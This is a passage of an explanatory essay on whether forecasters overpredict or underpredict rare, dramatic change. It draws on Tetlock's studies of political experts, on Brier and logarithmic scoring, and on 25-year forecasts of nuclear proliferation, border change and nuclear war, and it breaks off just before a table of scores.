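# Do forecasters overpredict or underpredict rare, dramatic change?

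## How a forecast of rare change can be too high or too low

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100% that a person assigns to a possible future event. For decades, researchers have collected such forecasts about wars, elections, epidemics and new technologies and compared them with what happened. Some have studied whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low when the event would break with the status quo, meaning the state of affairs at the time of the forecast. Forecasters overpredict change if the average probability they give it is higher than how often it occurs, and underpredict it if the average is lower.

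Three bodies of research seem to contradict each other. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts from the 1980s onwards. According to a summary of his 2005 book by the investment-research site CXO Advisory, he found that they gave too much probability to change from the status quo. The "superforecasters", people with top accuracy in the forecasting tournaments that Tetlock later helped to run, tend to keep their forecasts close to the status quo, and this tends to help their accuracy. In laboratory experiments, people who learn the odds from experience choose as if rare events were rarer than they are. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, by Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, helped to establish this pattern.

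Whether estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence are too high or too low depends on which of these results applies to them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median superforecaster in the tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Even that figure may be too high if people generally exaggerate dramatic change, but it may be much too low if they treat rare events as impossible.

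### Base rates, calibration and scores

A reference class is the set of cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and a base rate is how often a kind of event has happened among them. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues asked 42 questions, across two survey years, about whether a plausible candidate would declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years. The answer was yes for five, a base rate of 12%. That figure depends heavily on the choice of candidates. If the researchers had asked about Iceland, Fiji and the rest of the world's 200 or so states in both years, the same five cases would have given a base rate of little more than 1%.

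Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 events a 10% chance, about five of them happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the base rate for every country, without distinguishing riskier countries such as Pakistan from safer ones such as Iceland.

Researchers use scoring rules to reward discrimination as well. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Researchers often compare forecasters with the no-change benchmark, which gives every possible change a probability of 0%. If ten of 100 possible changes occur, the benchmark's average score is 0.10, which many human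 forecasters struggle to beat.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores −ln(0.2) = 1.61, and one who gave it a 30% chance scores 0.36. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when the forecaster gave what happened a probability near zero. In a worked example in *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), Brazil beats Ghana at football after one participant put 100% on a draw. That participant's Brier penalty is 1, the worst possible, while the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

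The choice of scoring rule matters even for forecasters who never say zero. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%, and one person says 0.1% while another says 1.9%. Both miss by 0.9 percentage points, so under the Brier score their errors add the same expected penalty, less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is about 0.014 for the low forecast and 0.003 for the high one, more than five times as large for the low forecast. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for this reason when the aim is to discourage forecasters from missing cataclysms. A good Brier record is also weak evidence of how well someone handles probabilities below 1%, because errors in that range barely affect the score.

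### Probability, weight and size

The claim that people "underestimate rare events" can mean that they state too low a probability, give the events too little weight in their decisions, or expect them to be smaller than they are. A person can underestimate an event in one of these ways and overestimate it in another.

Stated probabilities of rare events are often too high, partly because of noise, which is random scatter in the answers. Near zero, noise produces bias, meaning error that leans one way across many forecasts, because answers have little room to be too low. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* argues that on a scale from 0 to 1, stray answers pull the average towards the middle. If nine people in ten correctly say 2% and the tenth picks a number at random, the average will be around 7%, even though nobody holds a mistaken belief about the event. The median would still be 2%, so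 this distortion matters less for the XPT's headline figures, which are medians.

A decision weight is the influence that an outcome has on a choice, and it can differ from the probability that the same person states. In an experiment in Barron and Yechiam's *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* (2009), participants put the chance of a rare loss at 27%, though they had observed it about 16% of the time, and still took the gamble in 80% of rounds. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis, in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (2019), dispute that such choices and estimates really conflict. Either way, a finding about choices does not by itself show that stated probabilities, such as the 0.38%, are too low.

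Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, objects in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) to reducing a "collapse" or a "disaster" to a yes-or-no event, because this leaves out its size. Many harmful quantities, including war deaths, have fat tails, meaning that a few enormous cases dominate the total. For large thresholds K, the probability that such a quantity exceeds K falls roughly in proportion to K^(−α), where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average size of the cases beyond the threshold is then α/(α − 1) times K. With α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration, this average is 7.7 times the threshold.

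If a war that kills more than a million people has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 2% has doubled it. But if she pictures a war that kills just over a million, she expects a loss of 20,000 lives (2% of a million), when the correct figure is about 77,000. She has overestimated the probability but underestimated the expected loss. This can't happen with extinction, which has only one size, but it can with the XPT's other outcome, AI catastrophe. The tournament defined that as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so the toll could be anything from a tenth of the population to nearly all of it.

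Taleb and several co-authors later used this argument against forecasting tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that whoever decides which dangers deserve precautions is already making tacit probability judgments. They distinguish the accuracy of a forecast from the threshold at which a government issues a warning. In their illustration, someone with roughly a superforecaster's skill can catch 50% of real threats while raising false alarms on 16% of harmless cases, or use a lower threshold and catch 84% while raising false alarms on 50%. Among 1,000 candidate threats of which ten are real, the higher threshold would catch five and raise about 158 false alarms, while the lower one would catch about eight and raise 495.

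Those curves describe questions of middling difficulty, so the arithmetic probably overstates how well forecasters do on rare threats. But it does show why forecasters who are pressed to miss fewer disasters will raise more false alarms. A government may well accept 495 false alarms if a miss would be terrible enough, although the severity of a miss is no reason to report a higher probability.

### Ordinary, rare and unprecedented change

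Much of the evidence on forecasting concerns ordinary change, which happens in roughly 10 to 25% of cases. The nuclear questions above fall in this range, as do the 40 questions that Tetlock and colleagues asked about borders and secession, where nine changes in 25 years give a base rate of 23%. The tournament questions have similar or higher base rates, because the organisers chose events that experts thought 10 to 90% likely. Most of the laboratory work fits too. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reviews experiments in which "rare" means a chance below 20%. At these frequencies, a few hundred forecasts include dozens of changes, so a tendency to overpredict or underpredict change soon becomes visible.

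Other changes, such as pandemics, are much rarer, but forecasters still have a few past cases to count. Tetlock and colleagues call Covid-19 "grayish" rather than a "black swan", Taleb's term for an event that nobody saw coming, because microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years before. They expect the benefits of training and selecting forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, but concede that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefits disappear.

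With events this infrequent, the length of the forecast matters a great deal. If an event has probability p in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n periods is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. Adding up the yearly risks would instead give 100%, and averaging them would give 1%. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each year, which is a strong assumption for anything that depends on politics or technology.

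No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Tetlock and colleagues put nuclear war "in a category of its own" because its base rate since then is zero. But even if the annual risk had been 1% throughout, the world would still have had a 46% chance of getting from 1945 to 2022 without a nuclear war, so that record can't rule out a risk that high. Human extinction is even harder to estimate, since no forecaster could ever have a past instance to count. Anyone who wants a base rate must use one from a different class of events, such as the extinction of other species or the harm from earlier technologies, and the estimate will depend on which class they choose.

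The tools for expressing such judgments are also fairly new. Experts in Tetlock's early studies answered on a scale with steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round down anything closer to zero than to 10%. A 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance were therefore both recorded as zero. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that forecasts of existential risk need finer answer scales, suitable scoring rules and practice in judging probabilities below 1%.

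### Both errors in one set of forecasts

The same forecaster can both overpredict and underpredict change. For example, a forecaster might consider 100 possible changes. She gives 80 of them a 0% chance, and four of those happen. She gives the other 20 a 60% chance, and six of those happen. Her average forecast is 12% and the base rate is 10%, so she overpredicts change on average. But she underpredicts the changes she called impossible, since 5% of them happened.

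The table compares her forecasts with three alternatives on the same 100 events. The last row keeps her two groups of events but replaces her numbers with how often the events in each group happened.

| Forecasts | Average forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers: 0% and 60% | 12% | 0.10 | infinite (0.35 if 0% counts as 1%) |
| No change: 0% for all | 0% | 0.10 | infinite (0.47 if 0% counts as 1%) |
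| Base rate: 10% for all | 10% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Calibrated: 5% and 30% | 10% | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Her Brier score only matches that of always predicting no change, even though she can tell likelier changes from less likely ones, because her forecasts are too extreme at both ends. Her average alone would suggest lowering all her forecasts, but she should lower the ones at 60% and raise the ones at 0%. So a finding that forecasters overpredict change on average does not justify lowering a forecast of 0.5%.

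The choice of events can mislead just as badly. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) examines the habit of judging forecasters only by the extreme events that occurred. In the example, a forecaster who is certain of change in every case has a perfect record on the ten changes that happened, because the 90 false alarms aren't counted. Standard evaluation methods fail when events are selected this way. Lists of famous shocks that experts missed are therefore weak evidence on whether experts generally give shocks too little probability.

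Timing can cause the same mistake in a subtler way. A question such as "will this happen by 2030?" can be settled as yes at any time before the deadline, but as no only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 20% to each of 100 events, half with a deadline in five years and half in ten. After five years, the short questions have produced ten yeses and 40 noes, and about five of the long questions have also been settled as yes. That makes 15 yeses out of 55 settled questions, or 27%, so the forecaster seems to have underpredicted change even though every probability was correct. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) demonstrates the effect by simulating a forecaster who knows every probability exactly, and whose forecasts still look too low at every check before the final deadline. Many forecasts about AI have deadlines in 2030 or later, so an early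 count of the milestones reached will make the forecasters look more conservative than they were.

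## Political experts, 1984 to 2003

In the mid-1980s, Tetlock began asking political experts to put probabilities on future events. He continued for almost twenty years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their fields. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives the total as some 28,000 predictions, while a review of their popular book *Superforecasting* (2015) gives 82,361. The larger number probably counts each probability separately, since the typical question asked for three and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500.

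Jason Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* describes questions with three possible outcomes, each of which the expert rated from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. For a government, the outcomes might be losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. For the economy, they might be growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The middle option represented the status quo, and the other two represented less or more of something. Most questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead, so Tetlock could score most of the forecasts by 2003.

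The experts had little reason to try hard. Tetlock had to promise them anonymity to secure their cooperation, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues acknowledge in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the study gave nobody an incentive to perform at their best. Collins suspects that the experts gave many of their answers without much thought. The same people could probably have done better with more time and a prize to win.

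### Too much probability on change

According to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review for CXO Advisory, experts answering questions in their own field overpredicted change even more than "dilettantes", Tetlock's term for professionals answering questions outside their field. LeCompte doesn't give the average size of the error, so his review is not enough to justify a rule such as "halve any expert's forecast of change".

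Tetlock compared the experts with several mechanical rules. The crudest, which he calls the chimp, gives each of the three options the same probability. Others extend the recent past into the future. According to Gardner and Tetlock, the average expert did slightly better than the chimp and slightly worse than the rules that extend the recent past, while formal statistical models did best.

In their later paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues say that specialists struggled to beat well-informed outsiders and had trouble beating base rates on leadership turnover, policy changes and economic indicators. They reject the claim, often made in popular accounts, that experts are no better than chimps. Some knowledge clearly helped. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out on the blog Econlib (2007) that the undergraduates in the study, psychology majors at Berkeley, did far worse than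 the experts and worse even than the chimp. Gardner and Tetlock think that more knowledge helps much less beyond about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

The chimp also overpredicts change. It splits its probability evenly among three options, which puts 67% on the two that involve change. If the status quo holds half the time, that is 17 percentage points too much. An expert who has no idea what will happen and spreads her ten points almost evenly will make nearly the same error, without believing that change is coming. Part of the experts' bias may therefore come from the number of options they were given. If Tetlock had asked only whether anything would change, equally uncertain experts would have given answers closer to 50%.

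Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because the most confident experts overpredicted change the most. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock divided his participants into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Hedgehogs overpredicted change more than foxes, who more often forecast a modest change or none. Hedgehogs were also less accurate than random guessing, while foxes did better than chance and sometimes better than simple rules that predicted more of the same, though not by much. Neither political ideology nor access to classified information made such a difference.

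Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock asked the experts in advance how much a given outcome ought to change their minds, then used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, to calculate how much they should revise their beliefs. After a wrong forecast, foxes made 59% of the required revision and hedgehogs only 19%.

Yet the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and Collins reports that the hedgehog average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Hedgehogs with different big ideas erred in different directions, so many of their errors cancelled out. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose one hedgehog gives 80% to a boom and another gives 80% to a slump, and each leaves 10% for the status quo and 10% for the opposite change. Their average is 45% for a boom, 45% for a slump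 and still only 10% for the status quo.

### Why "impossible" events happened so often

The reviewer of *Superforecasting* reports that about 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. Only probabilities below 5% were rounded to zero, so rounding explains little of the 15% figure. Even if "little chance" also covers answers of 10%, these events happened more often than the experts predicted.

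When an outcome that an expert rated impossible happens, she may have overpredicted change rather than underpredicted it, because the outcome she ruled out could be the status quo. Suppose she is certain that a government will lose ground and gives that option all ten points, leaving none for the other two. If the government holds its position, she has overpredicted change by rating the status quo impossible.

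The 15% of zeros that came true and the 27% of sure things that failed may be largely the same mistake counted twice. If an expert puts everything on one of three outcomes in 100 answers, those answers contain 100 sure things and 200 zeros. If 27 of the sure things fail, 27 of the zeros must come true, because one of the three outcomes has to happen. That is 13.5% of the zeros, close to the 15% in Tetlock's data. The match is only approximate, since experts also gave zeros in less lopsided answers, but it suggests that the 15% mostly reflects general overconfidence rather than a particular tendency to miss change.

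For the same reason, the 15% doesn't apply to an event like human extinction. An option picked at random on a three-option question comes true a third of the time, so the outcomes that the experts dismissed were less than half as likely as a random pick. Extinction has no such one-in-three starting point. Tetlock's scale was also too coarse to show whether people who say 0.4% or 1% are too low. His data do show that experts who felt certain that something would or wouldn't happen should have been less certain.

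### Explanations for the bias

Tetlock's main psychological explanation is that people neglect base rates. If incumbents win 80% of elections, and a forecaster knows little else about the next one, she should expect the incumbent to win. But people tend to start from the case in front of them. If they can easily imagine how a government might collapse, they give collapse a high probability, even if similar governments have rarely collapsed.

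Experts also tended to forget that their own theories might be wrong. When Tetlock took their predictions apart, he found that they had almost always calculated the odds as if their reading of the situation were correct. Imagine an expert who thinks that a brittle regime has an 80% chance of falling within five years and a sturdy one only 10%. If she is 60% sure that a certain regime is brittle, her forecast should be

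0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%

If she ignores the possibility that the regime is sturdy, she will say 80%. But ignoring the alternative would also make a forecaster who thinks regimes are sturdy too sure that this one will survive, so the habit explains overconfidence better than it explains a tendency to predict change.

Scenarios provide a more direct explanation. Around the time of a Quebec independence referendum, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities for the basic question added up to 1. He then divided the possibilities into detailed scenarios, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, and asked for the probability of each. These should also have added up to 1, but Collins reports that the totals averaged 1.58, and 2.09 among the foxes.

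The excess arises because each scenario seems plausible when the expert considers it alone. Someone who gives the break-up of a country a 20% chance may well give four separate routes to it 10% each, for a total of 40%. Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely, but can also make it a better story. *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock's reply to critics on the website Cato Unbound, gives the example of a dam collapse in California that causes mass drowning. Forecasters often rate this as more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, which is logically impossible.

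LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised its probability more if it involved change than if it preserved the status quo. Scaling the inflated probabilities back down to a total of 100% would correct them only if they had all grown in proportion. Suppose an expert starts with 60% on the status quo and 40% on change, and imagining the scenarios raises these to 70% and 88%, a total of 158%. After rescaling, change has 88/158, or 56%, which is 16 points more than it started with, even though the expert has no new evidence.

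The effect was stronger in experts than in dilettantes, and in foxes than in hedgehogs. In the Canadian exercise, the foxes' rescaled forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. According to LeCompte, there is limited evidence that such exercises harm accuracy. If that evidence holds up, people who have spent years working out the many ways a disaster could happen are especially prone to overestimate its probability, even if they are otherwise careful and open-minded.

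Tetlock also blames the market for predictions. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he described a television show choosing between two possible guests on Saudi Arabia. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup. The other weighs the sources of instability against the forces that keep the country stable, and concludes that little will probably change. Tetlock thinks the show would obviously invite the first, and in his data the more overconfident experts tended to be more prominent in the media. Specialists may also have a professional motive. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts on nuclear proliferation benefit from seeing a high risk of it because this makes their knowledge more valuable, although prudent ones realise that too many false alarms will damage their credibility.

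Incentives nevertheless have the weakest support of these explanations. The forecasts were anonymous, so a bold one could not get anyone on television. Incentives could only have worked indirectly, by influencing who becomes a prominent expert or by teaching experts to exaggerate even in private. Some hedgehogs objected that experts make predictions to influence debate, not to be accurate, but according to LeCompte this motive was unrelated to thinking style or accuracy.

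### Were the tests fair?

Caplan, who usually defends experts, objected on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out the questions experts answer best. Tetlock excluded matters that any specialist would consider settled, using what his book calls the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan later added that Tetlock had made random guessing, the "chimp", look too good by offering only reasonable options. The chimp therefore assigned no probability to absurd outcomes such as growth of a million per cent.

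This is a good objection to the claim that experts barely beat chance. It is a weaker objection to the finding that they did badly against the more-of-the-same rules, which were tested on the same questions with the same options. As Collins notes, those rules are the better yardstick. Caplan's point does limit where the bias towards change applies. On a settled question, such as whether Switzerland will have a military coup next year, most experts would presumably have put zero on change and been right. If Tetlock had included hundreds of these questions, the average overprediction would have been smaller. His finding applies to questions on which informed people disagree, including the risk from AI.

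Tetlock asked his questions at both quieter and more turbulent moments, which matters because the no-change rule might do well only in calm times. The years from 1984 to 2003 included the collapse of the Soviet Union, the wars in Yugoslavia and the end of apartheid. But the experts faced far fewer independent shocks than the 28,000 forecasts might suggest. The Soviet collapse alone could determine the answers to questions about leaders, borders and economic growth in many countries at once. One or two more shocks on that scale might have changed how the experts compared with the simple rules.

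Bueno de Mesquita (2010) argues in *Judging Judgment* that statistical forecasting projects past patterns and so tends to fail when they break down, which he considers especially likely when decision makers face high stakes. The no-change rule is the extreme case, since it can have an excellent record until the day of a catastrophe. Its success in Tetlock's study is good evidence that experts expected too many ordinary political changes, but hardly any evidence about kinds of catastrophe that did not occur in those twenty years.

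Some experts defended their false alarms as deliberate. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, Tetlock describes supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who conceded that they had overestimated Saddam Hussein's arsenal but thought it "the right mistake", because underestimating him would have been worse. A preference like this can distort a forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster wants to minimise her squared error, but counts an error nine times as heavily if the event happens as if it does not. If she believes that the event has probability p, her best answer is

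9p / (9p + 1 − p)

She will therefore say 50% when she believes 10%.

Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such preferences, but Collins reports that none of these adjustments brought the hedgehogs level with the foxes. Extra credit for bold forecasts that came true did not close the gap either, and credit for near misses did so only when Tetlock made it implausibly generous. These comparisons do not rule out that both groups raise false alarms on purpose. But the hedgehogs' errors also included a great deal of misplaced optimism, which caution does not explain. LeCompte notes that extreme optimists, who expected too much change for the better, lowered the hedgehogs' accuracy along with the extreme pessimists.

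Hedgehogs foresaw some shocks that others missed. The Long Now Foundation (2007), in a summary of Tetlock's findings, credits them with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia, the invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. It also lists extreme predictions that failed, including a global depression, a nuclear attack by a developing country and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. Gardner and Tetlock concede that it is a value judgment whether the hits are worth the false alarms. A government that strongly wants early warnings might reasonably listen to hedgehogs, but it should not assume their probabilities are accurate.

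The short horizons are a more serious limitation for anyone interested in forecasts to 2100. Tetlock told a class organised by Edge (2015) that even at five years it is very hard to do appreciably better than random guessing, and that those who manage it do no better than simple extrapolation. He also told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short term but too little in the long term. If so, the bias he found in political experts would eventually reverse, and long-range forecasts that stay close to the status quo would tend to predict too little change. He gave no figures for the long-term half of this claim, and forecasts of one to five years cannot test it. The few 25-year questions he asked in the same project come closer to testing it.

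## Twenty-five-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border change

Tetlock's claim that people expect too little change in the long run is hard to test, because few old forecasts are precise enough to score. One example in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* is a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The forecast included no probability or margin of error, so it is unclear how large an error would make it wrong.

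As part of his project on political experts, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for the probability of nuclear proliferation and border changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. After the last deadline passed in 2022, Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers.

Each survey listed 21 potential nuclear powers, including a catch-all entry for terrorist groups. A country counted as a yes only if it officially declared that it had nuclear weapons and carried out at least one verifiable test explosion. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. These three countries account for all five yeses among the 42 questions, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes, whether by secession, force or negotiation. The nine that happened include the break-up of Sudan and a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine.

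### Errors in opposite directions

The forecasters overestimated the probability of proliferation and underestimated the probability of border change. In the table, a positive error means the average forecast was above the base rate. Errors are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Years ahead | Proliferation: base rate | Proliferation: error | Border change: base rate | Border change: error |
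|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | +2 (1 to 3) | 10% | −3 (−5 to −2) |
| 10 | 10% | 0 (−2 to 1) | 13% | −1 (−3 to 0) |
| 25 | 12% | +6 (3 to 8) | 23% | −3 (−5 to −1) |
| All | 8% | +2 (2 to 3) | 15% | −2 (−3 to −1) |

These results don't support the idea that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. Forecasters overpredicted proliferation most at 25 years, and their error on borders was about the same at 25 years as at five. Tetlock and colleagues describe only the five-year underprediction of border change as statistically significant, although the 25-year interval in their table also excludes zero.

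The errors are small compared with the forecasters' skill. At 25 years, their average Brier score for proliferation was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for always predicting no change. For borders, the scores were 0.15 and 0.23. In the main project, which had shorter horizons, the average expert did slightly worse than rules that extend the recent past.

The confidence intervals make the biases look more certain than they are. The intervals seem to reflect differences among the forecasters, but not the chance that history could have gone another way. Iran is the clearest example. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and non-specialists 46%. If Iran had tested a weapon by 2013, in time for both deadlines, seven of the 42 questions would have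 resolved yes, a base rate of 17%, and the overprediction would have shrunk from six percentage points to about one.

The border result is just as fragile, because each border change adds 2.5 percentage points to the base rate. If the border between Russia and Ukraine had not changed, the base rate would have been 20%, almost exactly the average forecast. Some of the outcomes are also open to dispute, and Tetlock and colleagues tested how recoding two of them would affect accuracy. Counting the Ethiopia–Eritrea case as no change would nearly eliminate the 25-year underprediction, and counting the border between China and India as changed would almost double it.

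If the difference between the two subjects is real, it may arise because a country must meet several conditions at once to become a nuclear power, while borders can change in many ways. The nuclear conditions include the technical means, a strong motive and the ability to withstand foreign pressure. If three independent conditions each have a 60% chance of being met, the chance that all three are met is only 22%, but a forecaster who finds each one plausible may say 40%. If five independent routes to border change each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 23%, but a forecaster who thinks of only two will say 10%. Tetlock asked for quick answers and did not lay out scenarios, so forecasters could easily have overlooked some routes. But two subjects are too few to test this explanation.

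### Do specialists exaggerate the dangers they study?

Tetlock and colleagues had expected professional self-interest to make the proliferation specialists raise too many false alarms. Instead, the specialists overpredicted proliferation less than non-specialists did. They overpredicted by an average of one point across all horizons, compared with three for non-specialists. At 25 years, the figures were four points (interval 0 to 8) and six points (4 to 9). These intervals overlap, so the specialists' smaller bias could be due to chance.

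There is much stronger evidence that specialists were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. At 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases of proliferation that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists put the probability of proliferation above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. For a randomly chosen pair of cases, one in which a country went nuclear and one in which it did not, the specialists' 25-year forecasts have a 97% chance of giving the first a higher probability, and the non-specialists' have an 89% chance.

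The political scientist Etel Solingen suggested that the non-specialists relied on a simple theory that threatened states build a bomb if they can. The forecasts mostly fit this. Non-specialists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance, compared with the specialists' 6%, and gave Japan and South Korea 10%, compared with 5%. Iran, the specialists' largest false alarm, was an exception. Another commentator, Poast, thinks non-specialists underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon (*Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, 2023).

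Specialists were no better than other forecasters at predicting border change. They underpredicted it by three points and the others by two, and both groups had a Brier score of 0.15 at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues favour an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that expertise helps most when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't already know. Proliferation has a fairly short list of preconditions, but each secession has its own history, and few people could be experts on Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus at once.

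Specialists sometimes, but not always, exaggerate the dangers of their field. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, by the US senator Richard Lugar (2005), reported the views of 85 security experts. Their median forecast was two new nuclear states within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea has tested a first weapon since then, and some respondents may already have counted it as a nuclear power. By comparison, the specialists in Tetlock's surveys gave probabilities that add up to about 3.4 new declared nuclear powers in 25 years. The actual number was three in the 25 years after 1988 and two in the 25 years after 1997.

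Lugar chose respondents whose opinions he valued and did not intend the survey as a scientific poll. Of these respondents, 79% thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much. The survey shows that these experts overpredicted proliferation, but it had no comparison group, so it does not show that they did so more than other people would have.

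Older forecasts have a similar record. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts and found them far more pessimistic than events justified. Independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. According to Yusuf, early Cold War analysts paid too much attention to whether a country could build a bomb and too little to whether it wanted one. But they also sometimes expected a country to get the bomb later than it did. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

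Warnings can also help prevent the events they describe. The think tank CNAS (2026) credits the United States and the international community with relative success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If governments acted because of alarming forecasts, some of those forecasts may look exaggerated because the warnings worked. That excuse is weaker for forecasters who were asked what would happen, since they should have allowed for governments' likely response.

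### How the forecasters judged risk over time

A forecaster who thinks a risk stays constant should compound it over longer periods. If she gives a country a 20% chance of going nuclear within five years, she should give it a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance within ten years and a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance within 25 years.

Suppose instead that she answers 20%, 30% and 50%. Her last two answers are 6 and 17 points below what compounding implies, an average gap of 11.5. Tetlock and colleagues used this measure to compare forecasters' real answers with two rules. The average gap was 8 points for compounding and 10 points for adding up the risks, so compounding described the forecasts somewhat better. But when people started with a five-year forecast of 10% or more, their later forecasts mostly rose by less than compounding implies.

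Tetlock and colleagues think that people stay too close to their first estimate. A forecaster who starts too high and then raises her forecast too slowly may end up near the truth, so the two errors could partly cancel out. The researchers also say that proliferation specialists came closest to compounding, although the overall difference between specialists and others on this measure was not statistically significant.

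Forecasts that rise slowly are not necessarily mistaken, however. The forecaster in the example may be unsure what kind of country she is dealing with. Say she thinks there is a 50% chance that its government is determined to get the bomb, with a 40% chance of success in each five-year period, and a 50% chance that it has no interest. Her forecasts should then be

- 5 years: 0.5 × 40% = 20%
- 10 years: 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 32%
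- 25 years: 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁵) = 46%

Rounded to the nearest 10%, these match her answers of 20%, 30% and 50%. If the country has no bomb after five years, it is more likely to be one that never wanted one, so the risk for the next five years is lower. Tetlock and colleagues reject the possibility that the risk itself changed over time between 1997 and 2022, but this objection applies even if each country's risk was constant. Some of the forecasters' apparent failure to compound may therefore have been sensible.

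Rounding can produce the opposite pattern. A forecaster who believes that the five-year risk is 4% should say 8% for ten years and 18% for 25. If the scale only allows steps of ten points, she will answer 0%, 10% and 20%. Those answers seem to jump impossibly from zero, although her reasoning is consistent.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not counting a warning shot. The next table gives the average answers and the constant annual risk that would produce each one.

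| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Implied annual risk | Others | Implied annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' averages are close to what a constant risk of about 0.5% a year would produce. The others' averages imply a much higher annual risk in the near future than later. Some of that decline would appear even if each person had compounded correctly, because averaging the forecasts of people who disagree makes the implied annual risk fall over time, just as one person's uncertainty between a high risk and a low one does.

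Specialists again saw less danger than non-specialists over 10 and 25 years, which is further evidence against routine exaggeration. Over 50 and 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same answers. People who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave war a higher probability at every horizon, and the correlation grew from 0.55 at 10 years to 0.77 at 100. This opinion can statistically account for about 59% of the variation in the 100-year forecasts (0.77 squared). People's forecasts of proliferation had almost no relation to their forecasts of war.

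Since no nuclear war had happened by 2022, the specialists scored better, with an average Brier score of 0.01 over the 10- and 25-year questions, compared with 0.06 for the others. But as Tetlock and colleagues point out, a single war would have reversed the ranking. The table shows the scores in the real world and in two imagined ones.

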